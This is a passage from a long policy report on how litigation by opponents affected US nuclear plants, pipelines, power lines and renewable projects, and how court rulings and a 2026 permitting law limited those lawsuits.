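The direct cost of licensing delays was too small to explain the nuclear industry's decline. By the mid-1980s, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, described nuclear power as an option that no electric utility would seriously consider. The main reason was cost, but Cohen cites estimates that each month's delay in getting a construction permit added only a third to two-thirds of one percent to the cost of a plant. At that rate, six months of hearings would add 2 to 4 percent.

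Actual costs rose far more than that. In *Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject*, Charles Komanoff (1985), an energy economist and critic of the industry, found that the capital cost of a new reactor had risen about sixfold after inflation since the early 1970s. He compared reactors with coal plants, which utilities would otherwise have built. Because its fuel was cheaper, a reactor could cost 20 to 40 percent more to build than a coal plant and still break even. Reactors cost about the same to build as coal plants at the start of the 1970s, 50 percent more by the end of the decade, and two to two and a half times as much for plants built in the 1980s. Komanoff blamed new safety requirements, strictly applied during construction, and managers who couldn't cope with them.

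Komanoff thought construction time mattered little in itself. The River Bend plant in Louisiana was built faster than average but still had the fourth-highest real cost per kilowatt in the industry.

The Three Mile Island accident made construction much slower and more expensive for the plants then being built, about a third of the American fleet according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. In their data, as reported in AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again*, American reactors under construction at the time of the accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and a median construction time 2.2 times as long. Their own summary, the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, describes the United States as an outlier.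 Costs rose more slowly in most of the other countries and fell in South Korea, where one utility designs, builds and runs all the plants.

The paper came from the Breakthrough Institute, which campaigns for nuclear power. *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) accused it of cherry-picking data and of misleading readers by using overnight costs, which leave out interest as if the plant were built in one night. Overnight costs therefore miss most of the harm that a stalled hearing or an idle finished plant does to a utility, but they still show that reactors became much more expensive even without the cost of delay.

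*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed account of why construction costs rose. Costs increased within all four standard American reactor designs, even as builders gained experience. In a breakdown of one common type into 61 parts, indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings made up 72 percent of the increase between 1976 and 1987. Workers also installed concrete and steel much more slowly, with a sharp drop in speed between 1979 and 1980. In one survey, skilled workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools and materials or for another crew to move.

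Eash-Gates and colleagues also studied the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, over the longer period from 1976 to 2017. They attributed about 30 percent of its cost increase to safety staff and inspectors interfering with work on site. Safety rules probably also contributed to some of the rest, through redesigns and low morale, but the method couldn't separate those effects. The 30 percent figure covers only the containment building, and it measures the effect of regulation, most of which intervenors had not requested.

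Some delays and cancellations had economic causes unrelated to safety. Growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after the 1973 oil embargo, and utilities found that they had ordered too much capacity. One company postponed four reactors at its Harris site in North Carolina by an average of 54 months. Between September and November 1974, financial problems delayed at least 19 reactors at 11 sites. Cancellations outnumbered new orders in 1975 and 1976, before the occupation of Seabrook and the accident at Three Mile Island, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. High interest rates then made each month of delay more expensive, whatever its cause.

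Georgia's more recent Vogtle expansion used a newer procedure that combines the construction permit and the operating licence and gives intervenors fewer opportunities to challenge a project. Even so, its estimated cost had risen from $14 billion to $25 billion by 2020, and the reactors were still unfinished.

The evidence suggests that the challenges were a minor cause of the industry's decline, though they were decisive at a few plants. Hearings added months to projects that were running years late for other reasons. Opponents had a larger effect when they changed the rules for everyone, as at Calvert Cliffs, or controlled a necessary approval, as at Shoreham. Nobody has measured how much pressure from intervenors contributed to the later tightening of safety rules. That is the biggest gap in the evidence, because changing rules are among the best-supported explanations for the rise in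 costs. Reactor sponsors were already short of customers and credit when the lawsuits reached them, so activists may find the success hard to repeat against an industry that has both.

### What replaced the missing reactors

Some of the cancelled plants needed no replacement because the demand they were meant to serve never appeared. Where utilities did need the power, they mostly burned coal, and American coal-fired generation nearly doubled between 1973 and 1990. The owners of the Zimmer nuclear plant in Ohio had almost finished it when the NRC stopped work in 1982 over faulty construction records and welds, and they converted it to burn coal.

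Coal smoke contains fine particles that cause heart and lung disease, so replacing nuclear power with coal also harms people. In a 2017 paper in *Nature Energy*, the economist Edson Severnini found that when the Tennessee Valley Authority closed two large nuclear plants, Browns Ferry and Sequoyah, in 1985 because of safety problems, its coal plants replaced the lost electricity almost exactly. He then compared areas around the coal plants that increased their output with other areas. Particle pollution rose near those plants, and babies in the worst-affected places weighed well over 100 grams less at birth on average. Low birth weight is associated with poorer health and lower earnings later in life. The birth-weight result is based on a small number of places, so it is less certain than the finding that coal replaced the nuclear power.

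The German case is larger. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany decided to close all its reactors, and had shut ten of seventeen by 2017. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to estimate which ones would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports filled most of the gap. Their 2019 working paper estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution and a total cost of about $12 billion a year, mostly the value of those lives. The version published in 2022 estimated the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. On either estimate, the closures cost more than Germany could plausibly have saved through lower accident risk and less nuclear waste.

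Neither study measures the effect of lawsuits. The Tennessee Valley Authority chose to shut its two plants, and the German government ordered the closures in Germany. All of these reactors were already built, whereas American intervenors mostly fought reactors that didn't yet exist. A plant that opponents blocked in 1978 might never have found customers. But where there were customers, coal plants would run in the reactor's place, as in the two studies, and the licensing hearings weighed this badly. After Calvert Cliffs, the AEC had to compare each reactor with the alternatives, but intervenors had no incentive to count the deaths from coal, only to stress the reactor's dangers.

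### What the opponents got right

Intervenors also found real problems. Ehrlich credits them with being the first to raise several general safety questions, including the reliability of the emergency core cooling system, which floods the reactor with water if its normal cooling fails. Licensing boards refused to settle that question one plant at a time, and the AEC took it up in a separate industry-wide proceeding and adopted stricter requirements. Consolidated Edison closed its first Indian Point reactor, north of New York City, rather than pay for a new cooling system.

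In 1974 a utility complained that intervenors in general had nothing to contribute. The appeal board disagreed, saying that in its experience intervenors had been the first to raise many substantial safety and environmental issues. After one contested review, a New Jersey utility had to move a planned plant from Newbold Island, which was too close to a large population, to Hope Creek, further down the Delaware River. At Hope Creek, someone who wasn't a formal intervenor pointed out that ships carrying liquefied natural gas regularly passed the site.

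Regulators had good reason to take arguments about accidents seriously. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the Rasmussen Report, the study it had relied on for the odds of a serious accident, and the accident at Three Mile Island followed two months later. Cohen concluded from the hearings that the long reviews reflected real ignorance about the reactors and that shortening the reviews could threaten safety. In Cohen's figures, arguments about accidents lengthened licensing the most. They were also the most likely to make a reactor safer, while procedural manoeuvres neither lengthened licensing nor improved safety.

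## Environmental review lawsuits against pipelines, power lines and other infrastructure

NEPA covers almost anything a federal agency builds, funds or approves, so after the Calvert Cliffs ruling in 1971, opponents of a pipeline, a highway or a timber sale could make the complaint that had succeeded against the Atomic Energy Commission, that an agency had not properly studied a project's environmental effects. Most of these opponents had no licensing board to argue before, so they had to wait for the agency to finish its review and then sue.

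### How a NEPA suit runs

More than 100,000 federal agency actions a year fall under NEPA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025). About 95 percent are routine and covered by a "categorical exclusion", so they need no study. Another 4 percent get an environmental assessment, a shorter study of whether the effects would be significant. If not, the agency issues a finding saying so and goes ahead. One percent or fewer get a full environmental impact statement.

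Opponents can claim that the agency chose the wrong level of review, for instance by writing an assessment when the law required a full statement. Some accuse an agency of splitting one large project into pieces that each look too small to matter. They can also accept the level of review and challenge the study itself, usually for leaving something out.

Until December 2026, NEPA had no provision that let opponents sue, so they sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agencies. A judge decided the case without a jury and normally looked only at the agency's record, the documents it had when it made the decision. Opponents therefore did much of their work before suing, during the public comment period, when they could add their own studies and objections to the record. A judge could refuse to hear an argument that nobody had raised during that period.

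Plaintiffs could show standing more easily than in most federal cases. Someone who hiked in the valley that a pipeline would cross could qualify, and an environmental group could sue on behalf of a member who hiked there. A company could not sue if its only injury was lost money.

Opponents generally had six years to sue, and a judge who found a serious error would ordinarily cancel the approval. A law that President Trump signed on December 3, 2026 cuts that deadline to 150 days and allows judges only to send a flawed review back to the agency, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). All the evidence below comes from cases under the old rules.

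A forest project in northern California shows the whole sequence. In 2012 the US Forest Service approved the Smokey Project, which would have thinned and burned about 7,000 acres to reduce wildfire risk. The agency had written only an environmental assessment, not a full environmental impact statement. Conservation Congress, a Montana group, sued in September 2013 on behalf of the northern spotted owl, a threatened species. In February 2017 a judge agreed that the agency had not looked hard enough at the owl's habitat or at alternatives, and halted the project until it supplied more analysis. The agency did, and the judge lifted the order in March 2018. Conservation Congress appealed and lost in June 2019. In 2020, before much work had begun, the largest wildfire in California's recorded history burned the whole site.

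The story comes from *The Procedural Hangover* by the Breakthrough Institute, which wants Congress to restrict NEPA suits and chose the story for effect. The institute concedes that nobody can tell how much difference 7,000 acres would have made to a fire that burned more than a million. But the legal steps are ordinary. The plaintiffs won on a valid objection, the agency fixed the paperwork and kept its plan, and nearly six years passed between the first filing and the last ruling.

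### How often opponents sue

Estimates of the litigation rate range from a fraction of one percent to almost two thirds, mostly because researchers divide by different totals. The legal scholars John Ruple and Kayla Race estimated that opponents challenge about one in 450 of all NEPA decisions, including routine exclusions, and concluded that critics may overstate the burden of litigation. Bennon and Wilson thought that figure was of little use for understanding infrastructure litigation, since almost nobody sues over a routine exclusion.

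They took 355 energy and transport projects whose final impact statements came out between 2010 and 2018, and searched three legal databases for suits against each one, including suits that ended without a ruling. They found suits against 100 projects, or 28 percent, all before the project was in operation, and 89 of the 100 involved a NEPA claim. These are the rates for the larger groups:

| Type of project | Number in sample | Share sued | Average length of review |
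| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solar | 22 | 64% | 2.4 years |
| Pipelines | 18 | 50% or 56% | 2.1 years |
| Light rail | 16 | 50% | 5.1 years |
| Wind | 13 | 38% | 3.6 years |
| Transmission lines | 42 | 31% | 3.8 years |
| New highways | 31 | 26% | 9.6 years |
| Highway improvements | 71 | 20% | 7.1 years |

The article gives both figures for pipelines, and with 18 projects they differ by only one pipeline. The other energy groups are also small. In a regression that controlled for other project features, only solar had a statistically significant link to litigation.

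Energy projects finished environmental review quickly and were then sued, while highways spent most of a decade in review and faced fewer suits. Bennon and Wilson think funding explains much of the difference. A private developer has capital at risk during the review and would rather get a decision, even from a judge. A state highway department is spending public money and can keep revising its study until opponents have few grounds to sue. If they are right, the low rate of lawsuits against highways partly reflects delay that opponents caused without suing.

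By autumn 2022, 47 percent of the 355 projects were operating and sponsors had formally cancelled 14 percent. Projects that faced a lawsuit were more likely to be cancelled, even after allowing for the type of project, but the lawsuits may not have caused the cancellations. Opponents may pick weak projects, and a sponsor with poor finances may give up at the first obstacle. Bennon, who runs an infrastructure research programme at Stanford, and Wilson don't campaign for either side. They think NEPA has probably been good for the American environment on balance, but also that it creates something close to a veto.

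### Losing slowly

*Understanding NEPA Litigation*, by the Breakthrough Institute and the law firm Holland & Knight, covers 387 appeals from 2013 to 2022. Agencies won about 80 percent of all the appeals and 71 percent of those about energy projects. The institute's follow-up, *The Procedural Hangover*, adds trial court cases for a total of more than 1,400. In 26 percent of the rulings, the court found a flaw and ordered the agency to fix it. The median project spent a year and seven months in court, and 7 percent spent more than six years.

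So opponents lose about three in four cases, and the cases they lose still take a year and a half. The institute concludes that most of these suits serve to delay. The law professor Eric Biber objects in Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA’s Impact* (2025) that the data can't support that conclusion. Many suits never produce a ruling that the legal databases record, and those probably end sooner, so the average case may be shorter than the institute's figures suggest. A low success rate also doesn't show that the suits were frivolous, because an agency that knows its study is defective has good reason to settle or redo it, which would leave judges with the cases the agency expected to win. Biber adds that the threat of a suit may improve projects that nobody challenges, which a dataset of lawsuits leaves out.

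The institute's headline averages may also overstate how long lawsuits delay projects. The 4.2-year average for appealed cases runs from the day the agency published its study to the last appeal ruling, so it includes the months before anyone sued. More importantly, it measures how long the dispute lasted, which is not always how long the project waited. The institute reports that litigation delayed energy projects by 3.9 years on average, but some developers keep building during the lawsuit.

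*Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*, a study by Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute that has been relatively cautious about permitting reform, tracked large wind and solar projects that finished NEPA review between 2009 and 2023. Opponents sued over 12 of the 32 solar projects with full impact statements and eight of the 16 wind projects. Trial courts usually ruled within about a year, and appeals commonly took at least two more. Four of the 12 solar projects were producing power before the final appeal ruling.

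Projects challenged in court took an average of 41.2 months to go from approval to operation, compared with 40.9 months for the others. But wind projects with a lawsuit took about 16 months longer than those without, while solar projects with a lawsuit took about 15 months less. One likely reason these solar projects were faster is that many were on an Obama administration fast track, with federal loan guarantees available only if construction began by September 2011. The sample is too small for proper statistical analysis, and the comparison leaves out projects that were abandoned.

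Three projects were canceled at least partly because of litigation, and six more had long delays. But litigation is only part of why projects took so long. The same institute's magazine, Resources, reports that 11 of 24 solar projects and six of 14 wind projects needed more than four years after approval to start operating, and that some of those delays came from financing trouble and probably from waits for grid connections.

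The fast-track projects also suggest that shortening reviews can invite lawsuits. Plaintiffs challenged 13 of them in court, complaining that the haste had produced poor studies and too little consultation with tribes. The researchers found no new suits filed after early 2014 against the Bureau of Land Management, which had approved most of the projects. Opponents had mostly lost, and they may have decided that they got more by negotiating during the review. The bureau and the developers may also have learned to avoid contested sites.

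### A pipeline that died and a pipeline that was built anyway

Dominion Energy and Duke Energy planned the Atlantic Coast Pipeline to carry natural gas about 600 miles from West Virginia to North Carolina. They announced it in 2014 with an estimated cost of around $5 billion and expected to finish in late 2018. Federal regulators approved it in October 2017. But the route crossed national forests, the Appalachian Trail and the habitat of several endangered species, so it needed several more permits, which environmental groups challenged one by one in the federal appeals court in Richmond.

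In 2018 that court threw out an endangered species approval and a National Park Service permit. The agencies issued replacements, but the opponents challenged the new species approval too, and the court suspended it that December. The companies stopped all construction and never restarted. A week after the suspension, the court cancelled the Forest Service's permit, partly because the agency had raised concerns about landslides and erosion and then dropped them without a good explanation. In January 2020 it cancelled a state air permit for a compressor station in a historic Black community in Virginia.

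The companies building the Atlantic Coast Pipeline took one issue, its crossing of the Appalachian Trail, to the Supreme Court and won 7–2 in June 2020. Three weeks later they cancelled the pipeline. Its expected cost had reached $8 billion and its finish date had slipped to 2022. They blamed, among other things, a Montana judge's ruling in a case about the Keystone XL oil pipeline. That ruling had cast doubt on a general permit that pipelines across the country used for stream crossings. The day after the cancellation, the Supreme Court suspended the ruling for every pipeline except Keystone XL.

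Litigation was probably the main reason the Atlantic Coast Pipeline was cancelled, but other factors contributed. Virginia had just passed a law requiring Dominion to phase out fossil fuel power, which weakened the case for more gas, and Dominion sold most of its gas transmission business on the day it dropped the pipeline. NEPA played only a minor role in the litigation. The most damaging rulings rested on laws that restrict what a builder may do to a species or a forest, and each corrected approval could be challenged again. Duke has since contracted for gas from an expansion of an existing pipeline system, so some of the fuel will probably arrive by another route.

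The Dakota Access Pipeline, which carries oil from North Dakota to Illinois, was built despite a lawsuit. Most of its 1,172 miles ran over private land and needed no federal approval, but it did need approval to cross under Lake Oahe, a reservoir on the Missouri River just upstream of the Standing Rock Sioux reservation. The Army Corps of Engineers approved the crossing in July 2016 after writing an environmental assessment. The tribe sued within days, fearing for its water, and in September a judge refused to halt construction.

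The Obama administration stopped work at the lake under pressure from thousands of protesters camped nearby. It withheld the final permission, an easement for the land under the lake, and in December 2016 called for a fuller study. The Trump administration granted the easement in February 2017, and oil was flowing by June. The pipeline started about five months late, and the lawsuit probably caused little of that delay.

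Two weeks after oil began flowing, the judge ruled that the Corps had not properly considered how a spill would affect the tribe's fishing and hunting rights. He sent the study back to the Corps but left the easement in force. In 2020 he ordered a full environmental impact statement, cancelled the easement and told the company to empty the pipeline. In January 2021 the appeals court upheld the first two orders but overturned the shutdown because the judge had not made the findings an injunction requires. Oil kept flowing under the lake even though the tribe had won its central legal argument.

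The Atlantic Coast opponents got to court before most of the pipe was buried, while the tribe won its best ruling after oil was already flowing. The Mountain Valley Pipeline faced many of the same opponents as the Atlantic Coast project, in the same court, but its outcome differed from both earlier cases because Congress intervened.

### The Sierra Club and coal

Ellen's 2023 proposal for AI took the Sierra Club's campaign against coal plants as its model. In the early 2000s, American companies were planning roughly 200 new coal plants. The Sierra Club set out to oppose nearly all of them and credits the campaign, later called Beyond Coal, with stopping more than 170. From 2010 it also pressed utilities to close existing plants, and by 2020 it counted more than 300 of about 530 as closed or promised for closure.

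NEPA played a small part, because most coal plants don't need the kind of federal approval that triggers a review. The lawyers mainly contested air pollution permits issued by state agencies. They also went before the state commissions that set electricity prices and argued that a new coal plant would be a bad deal for customers. Bennon and Wilson's sample includes only two coal plants. Neither faced a lawsuit, and at least one was cancelled.

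The campaign's best legal result came in a Sierra Club case about one small coal unit in Utah. In November 2008, an appeals board inside the Environmental Protection Agency ruled that the agency had not justified leaving carbon dioxide out of the unit's permit. The ruling left developers elsewhere unsure whether their own permits would hold.

Nobody has a good estimate of how many plants would have been cancelled or closed without the campaign. Cheap gas is the obvious alternative explanation. American gas prices fell from an average of almost $9 per million British thermal units in 2008 to under $4 in 2009, as shale drilling increased supply, and they stayed low for most of the next decade. The economists John Coglianese, Todd Gerarden and James Stock attributed 92 percent of the fall in American coal production between 2008 and 2016 to gas becoming cheaper relative to coal, and 6 percent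 to environmental regulation. Their study covers coal production, most of which went to existing plants, so it provides little evidence about proposed plants. But it does make it hard to give the campaign most of the credit for the later closures.

The cancellations of 2006 to 2008 are harder to attribute to cheap gas, because gas was still expensive. But construction costs were also rising, and banks expected Congress to put a price on carbon. In 2007 the buyers of the Texas utility TXU dropped eight of its eleven planned coal units as part of the takeover, after talks with two other environmental groups.

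I think the lawsuits helped stop coal plants, but their effect depended on the fall in gas prices. A coal plant finished in 2008 would probably have run for decades, because its owners had already paid for it. A plant that spent 2007 and 2008 fighting over its air permit had not started construction when gas prices collapsed, so its sponsor could still cancel it. The two-year delay became permanent because a cheaper substitute appeared, which the Sierra Club's lawyers did not know would happen.

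### Suits against wind, sun and wires

None of these laws requires a plaintiff's cause to be good for the climate, and solar projects had the highest litigation rate among the larger project groups in Bennon and Wilson's data. Under NEPA, judges ask whether the agency studied the harm that the plaintiff describes, which is usually local. They don't weigh damage to a patch of desert against the coal that a solar farm would displace.

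Most plaintiffs in lawsuits against wind and solar projects were local environmental groups and tribes. In December 2010 the Quechan Tribe won an order halting the Imperial Valley solar project in California, on federal land that the tribe considered culturally important. The developers sold the project within months, and the new owner built it on nearby farmland instead, under another name. In Nevada, a court made the Bureau of Land Management redo its approval of the Searchlight wind farm, which was never built. A labour organization challenged the air permit of a geothermal plant in California, and the case and the new permit together delayed the project by about seven years.

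Power lines are vulnerable to lawsuits because one missing section makes the rest useless. The Cardinal-Hickory Creek line was meant to carry mostly wind power 102 miles from Iowa to Wisconsin. Conservation groups objected to about a mile of it, where it crossed a wildlife refuge on the Mississippi. A federal judge blocked the crossing in 2022 and again in 2024, while the developers built nearly all the rest of the line. An appeals court lifted the second order in May 2024, and the line began operating that September, about nine months behind schedule.

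Some plaintiffs had commercial reasons to like the result. William Koch, whose company traded coal and petroleum coke, chaired and helped fund the group that fought the Cape Wind project for years. He also owned a house overlooking the water where the turbines would have stood, and the courts did not need to decide which interest mattered more to him.

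## How courts and Congress limited these lawsuits

The Mountain Valley Pipeline was finished because Congress passed a law about that one pipeline. Congress had done the same for an Alaskan oil pipeline in 1973 and a Tennessee dam in 1979. This is the easiest response to obstruction because members have to agree about only one project. Narrowing the lawsuits took much longer. The Supreme Court did some of it in 1978 and much more in 2025, and Congress then rewrote the general rules in the law that President Trump signed on December 3, 2026.

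### Laws to rescue a single project

In 1968 oil companies found an enormous oil field at Prudhoe Bay, on Alaska's Arctic coast, and planned an 800-mile pipeline to a port in the south. Three environmental groups sued, arguing that the government had not studied the environmental effects. They also argued that the project violated a 1920 law that limited a pipeline's strip of federal land to 25 feet on either side of the pipe, which was too narrow for the builders' machinery. A federal judge stopped the project in April 1970, less than four months after NEPA took effect.

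After the government spent two years on an environmental impact statement, the judge let the Trans-Alaska Pipeline go ahead. In February 1973 the D.C. Circuit stopped it again because its right-of-way exceeded the legal width limit, without deciding whether the study was good enough. Congress could undo that ruling by allowing a wider strip, and it did so in November. In the same law, it declared the study sufficient and barred nearly all further suits. The Senate had split evenly in July over barring the suits, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in favor. By the time President Nixon signed the law, Arab oil producers had cut off shipments to the United States.

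The delay did improve the pipeline. The companies had first planned to bury almost all of it, and hot oil would have thawed the frozen ground around the pipe. They eventually built about half of it above ground. Government geologists had raised the same problem, so the lawsuit was only partly responsible for the change.

The case for Tellico Dam, in Tennessee, was much weaker. The Tennessee Valley Authority had almost finished the dam when opponents sued over the snail darter, a small fish that a zoologist had found in the river in 1973. In TVA v. Hill (1978), the Supreme Court held that the Endangered Species Act forbade the agency to complete the dam, whatever the cost. Congress responded within months by creating a committee of senior officials who could exempt a project from the act. The committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico, because even the remaining work would cost more than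 the dam was worth. Tennessee's members of Congress then slipped an exemption into a spending bill. The House adopted the exemption in under a minute, and President Carter signed the bill in September 1979, fifteen months after the Supreme Court's ruling. The reservoir filled that winter.

Congress rescued the Mountain Valley Pipeline in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of June 2023, which also raised the federal debt limit. Joe Manchin, a West Virginia senator whose vote the Democrats needed, had pushed for the rescue. The act approved the pipeline's remaining permits, gave the Army Corps of Engineers 21 days to issue its own, and barred courts from reviewing any of them. The appeals court in Richmond halted work anyway in July, and the Supreme Court lifted the halt about two weeks later. Gas began to flow in June 2024, more than five years late. The pipeline's cost had risen from about $3.5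 billion to nearly $8 billion, and the act did not compensate its owners for the increase.

A sponsor has to keep its project going long enough for Congress to step in. The companies behind the Atlantic Coast Pipeline cancelled it in 2020, three years before Congress helped the nearby Mountain Valley Pipeline. The projects Congress rescued also had determined supporters there, which an ordinary solar farm does not have.

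### The Supreme Court pulls judges back

Vermont Yankee v. Natural Resources Defense Council (1978) grew out of two nuclear cases. In the first, the D.C. Circuit found the Atomic Energy Commission's hearing on radioactive waste inadequate, although the agency had held every proceeding the statutes required. In the second, about a planned plant at Midland, Michigan, the same court faulted the agency for not considering whether saving electricity could make the reactor unnecessary. Intervenors had raised the idea but offered little detail.

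The Supreme Court reversed both rulings without dissent. It held that judges may not invent procedures that Congress did not require, and that NEPA's requirements for agencies are "essentially procedural". An opponent who wants an agency to study an alternative must explain it well enough for the agency to respond. The Court warned against treating hearings as "a game or a forum to engage in unjustified obstructionism".

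After Vermont Yankee, opponents could no longer ask friendly judges for extra hearings, but they could still challenge the content of an agency's environmental study. Lower courts continued to ask whether the agency had taken a "hard look" at each effect. Most of the suits against pipelines, highways and solar farms came after the decision, so it changed the arguments in NEPA suits more than it reduced their number.

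Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County (2025) limited these lawsuits further. The federal Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, after completing an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit cancelled the approval because the study did not adequately cover the extra drilling the railway would encourage or the refining of the oil on the Gulf Coast. The Supreme Court reversed 8–0, with three justices relying on the narrower ground that the board had no power to reject a railway because of what people would do with the oil.

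The majority told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" on which effects to study and in how much depth. An agency need not examine separate projects upstream or downstream. This weakens the method Bennon and Wilson described, in which an opponent searches a study for omissions.

The Court also limited the remedy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), a flaw in a study may no longer justify cancelling a project unless there is reason to think the agency would reject the project after studying it more. An agency that wants the project built would rarely do so. In May 2025, eighteen months before Congress acted, opponents who sued for delay therefore lost much of what they were after.

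Three weeks later, in Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas, the Court held six to three that only a party to the commission's licensing proceeding could challenge the licence in court. Texas and a landowning company had sued over a licence for a private site to store used reactor fuel. Neither was a party, because Texas had only sent comments and the commission had refused to admit the company. The commission therefore has considerable control over who can contest its licences in court, although anyone it refuses to admit can still appeal against the refusal.

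### One licence instead of two

Finished reactors had sat idle at Seabrook and Shoreham while officials and opponents argued over the operating licence. In 1989 the NRC offered utilities a single licence for building and running a plant, and Congress wrote that option into law in the Energy Policy Act of 1992. The licence lists the tests the finished reactor must pass. Before the utility loads fuel, an opponent can get a hearing only by showing that the plant has failed or will fail one of those tests and that people would be less safe as a result. The NRC may let the reactor run while the hearing continues.

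Utilities did not get their first such licence until 2012, for the two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia. The reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion.

Later reforms mostly tried to make the NRC itself faster. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, cut the fees that developers of advanced reactors pay. It also told the NRC to decide within 25 months on standard designs at existing nuclear sites, and to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not needlessly limit the benefits of nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to decide on any new reactor within 18 months and to finish overhauling its rules, including those for public hearings, by November 2026. He dismissed one of its commissioners that June. Little of this concerned intervenors, who had few new reactors to oppose.

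### The 2026 permitting law

The 2023 debt-limit law also amended NEPA for every project. It gave agencies two years and normally 150 pages for an impact statement, and one year and 75 pages for an assessment. It let project sponsors sue agencies that missed these deadlines, but did not change the rules for lawsuits by opponents.

Congress addressed the lawsuits in the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced on September 30, 2026. According to Joule Post, the Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19, using a House tax bill as the vehicle, and the House accepted the text unchanged on December 1 by 249 to 176.

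The law sets a 150-day deadline, allows judges only to send a flawed review back, and limits who may sue. People can sue only over issues they raised during the public comment period, and they must allege direct harm.

These terms were in the bill from the start. In his memo *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), David Bookbinder, an environmental lawyer who opposed the bill, reviews its section on judicial review and quotes the provision that a project's authorization "shall remain in effect" while the agency corrects its errors.

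The old deadline was six years, the general limit for civil suits against the federal government under 28 U.S.C. § 2401(a), though some coverage gave it as five. Some projects already had shorter deadlines. Large projects in the federal fast-track programme FAST-41 had two years, and highways had had 150 days since 2012. Bookbinder doesn't think the new deadline will hurt opponents much, because those who followed the review usually want to sue quickly anyway. It mainly affects opponents who would rather wait until the sponsor has spent more on the project.

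The limit on remedies is a much bigger change because it removes the reason to bring a NEPA suit only for delay. If it had applied in 2017, the judge in the Smokey forest case could have asked for a better study of the owl but could not have stopped the thinning because of flaws in the existing one. The judge in the Dakota Access case could not have cancelled the easement under Lake Oahe. Judges also can no longer grant a preliminary injunction for a NEPA violation alone.

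The limit on plaintiffs makes each person's right to sue depend on comments they wrote months or years earlier. Bookbinder gives the example of two groups, only one of which raises a problem in its comments. If the agency responds poorly and that group decides not to sue, the other group cannot, however serious the problem has turned out to be. Under the older practice, the second group could sue as long as somebody had raised the problem.

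Suits also skip the trial court and go straight to the federal appeals court for the region where the project lies. That should save time, although lawyers told Law360 that it won't necessarily produce faster results (*Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push*).

The new deadline applies to suits filed on or after December 3, 2026. The comment requirement applies only to projects whose comment period comes after that date, so opponents of projects already past that stage temporarily keep their old rights. Agencies have until June 1, 2027 to rewrite their procedures.

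Beyond NEPA, the law also changes permitting under the Clean Water Act. Nationwide permits, the kind that pipelines use to cross streams, now last ten years instead of five. A state that refuses to certify a project under the act must justify its refusal with clear and convincing evidence, an unusually heavy burden. Under the version that senators released in November, judges could order a fix for a faulty permit to fill rivers or wetlands only where the defect posed an "imminent and substantial danger" to health or the environment, according to Bookbinder's second memo, *The Managers’ Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026).

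These parts matter because laws other than NEPA caused most of the Atlantic Coast Pipeline's legal setbacks. A plaintiff can still ask a judge to halt a project for violating the Endangered Species Act, though the bill as introduced raised the standard for a preliminary halt from a likelihood of winning to a "substantial likelihood". The law also has little effect on the county zoning decisions that most data centers depend on.

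### What environmental groups objected to

Opponents of the law argued that agencies would have little reason to do environmental reviews properly the first time if the worst a court could do was order more paperwork. Bookbinder imagined a two-page impact statement declaring that a coal plant in the middle of a poor neighbourhood would do no significant harm. Sambhav Sankar of Earthjustice, an environmental law group, argued in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* (2026) that enforcement would become virtually impossible, "especially against bad faith actors".

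Biber argues that the threat of a suit can improve even projects that nobody challenges, which supports this objection, since the law removes most of that threat. But Bookbinder himself concedes that the rule on remedies changes less than it seems to. Judges had already become reluctant to cancel permits, especially after Seven County, because they knew that an agency would probably approve the same project again after a better study.

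In *Senate Bipartisan Permit Reform Bill Would Upend Many Environmental Laws*, the law professor Michael Gerrard (2026) worried about a title of the bill called "Project Certainty". It would bar federal agencies from revoking or materially changing most existing permits, even if circumstances change. Supporters wanted this partly to protect wind and solar farms from the Trump administration, which had been blocking them. Gerrard noted that it would also stop a later Democratic president from blocking fossil fuel projects approved under Trump.

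The groups also disputed the law's climate benefits. The law makes it easier to build long power lines, which wind and solar farms need. According to Bookbinder, the sponsors relied on a study by the research firm Rhodium Group, which gave a middle estimate of a 3 percent cut in the power sector's emissions in 2040. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), which lost Vermont Yankee, calculated that emissions would rise if the administration kept obstructing clean energy. In its *Q&A* (2026), NRDC also complained that the bill had gone through the Senate without a hearing or outside amendments. Geman's *Trump signs landmark energy permitting bill into law* (2026) reports criticism that the law weakens the role of Native American tribes in historic preservation reviews.

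Some of these losses fall on people with no interest in obstruction. A tribe worried about its drinking water and a group that wants a pipeline to fail use the same legal claim, so limits on that claim affect both.

### Why Congress acted when it did

The bill's supporters blamed lawsuits for stopping projects. *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (S. 5653)* (2026), from the conservative clean energy group ClearPath Action, says the bill "stops years of lawsuits from killing projects that are already approved". The bill's limits on plaintiffs reflect that view, as each addresses a familiar complaint from developers.

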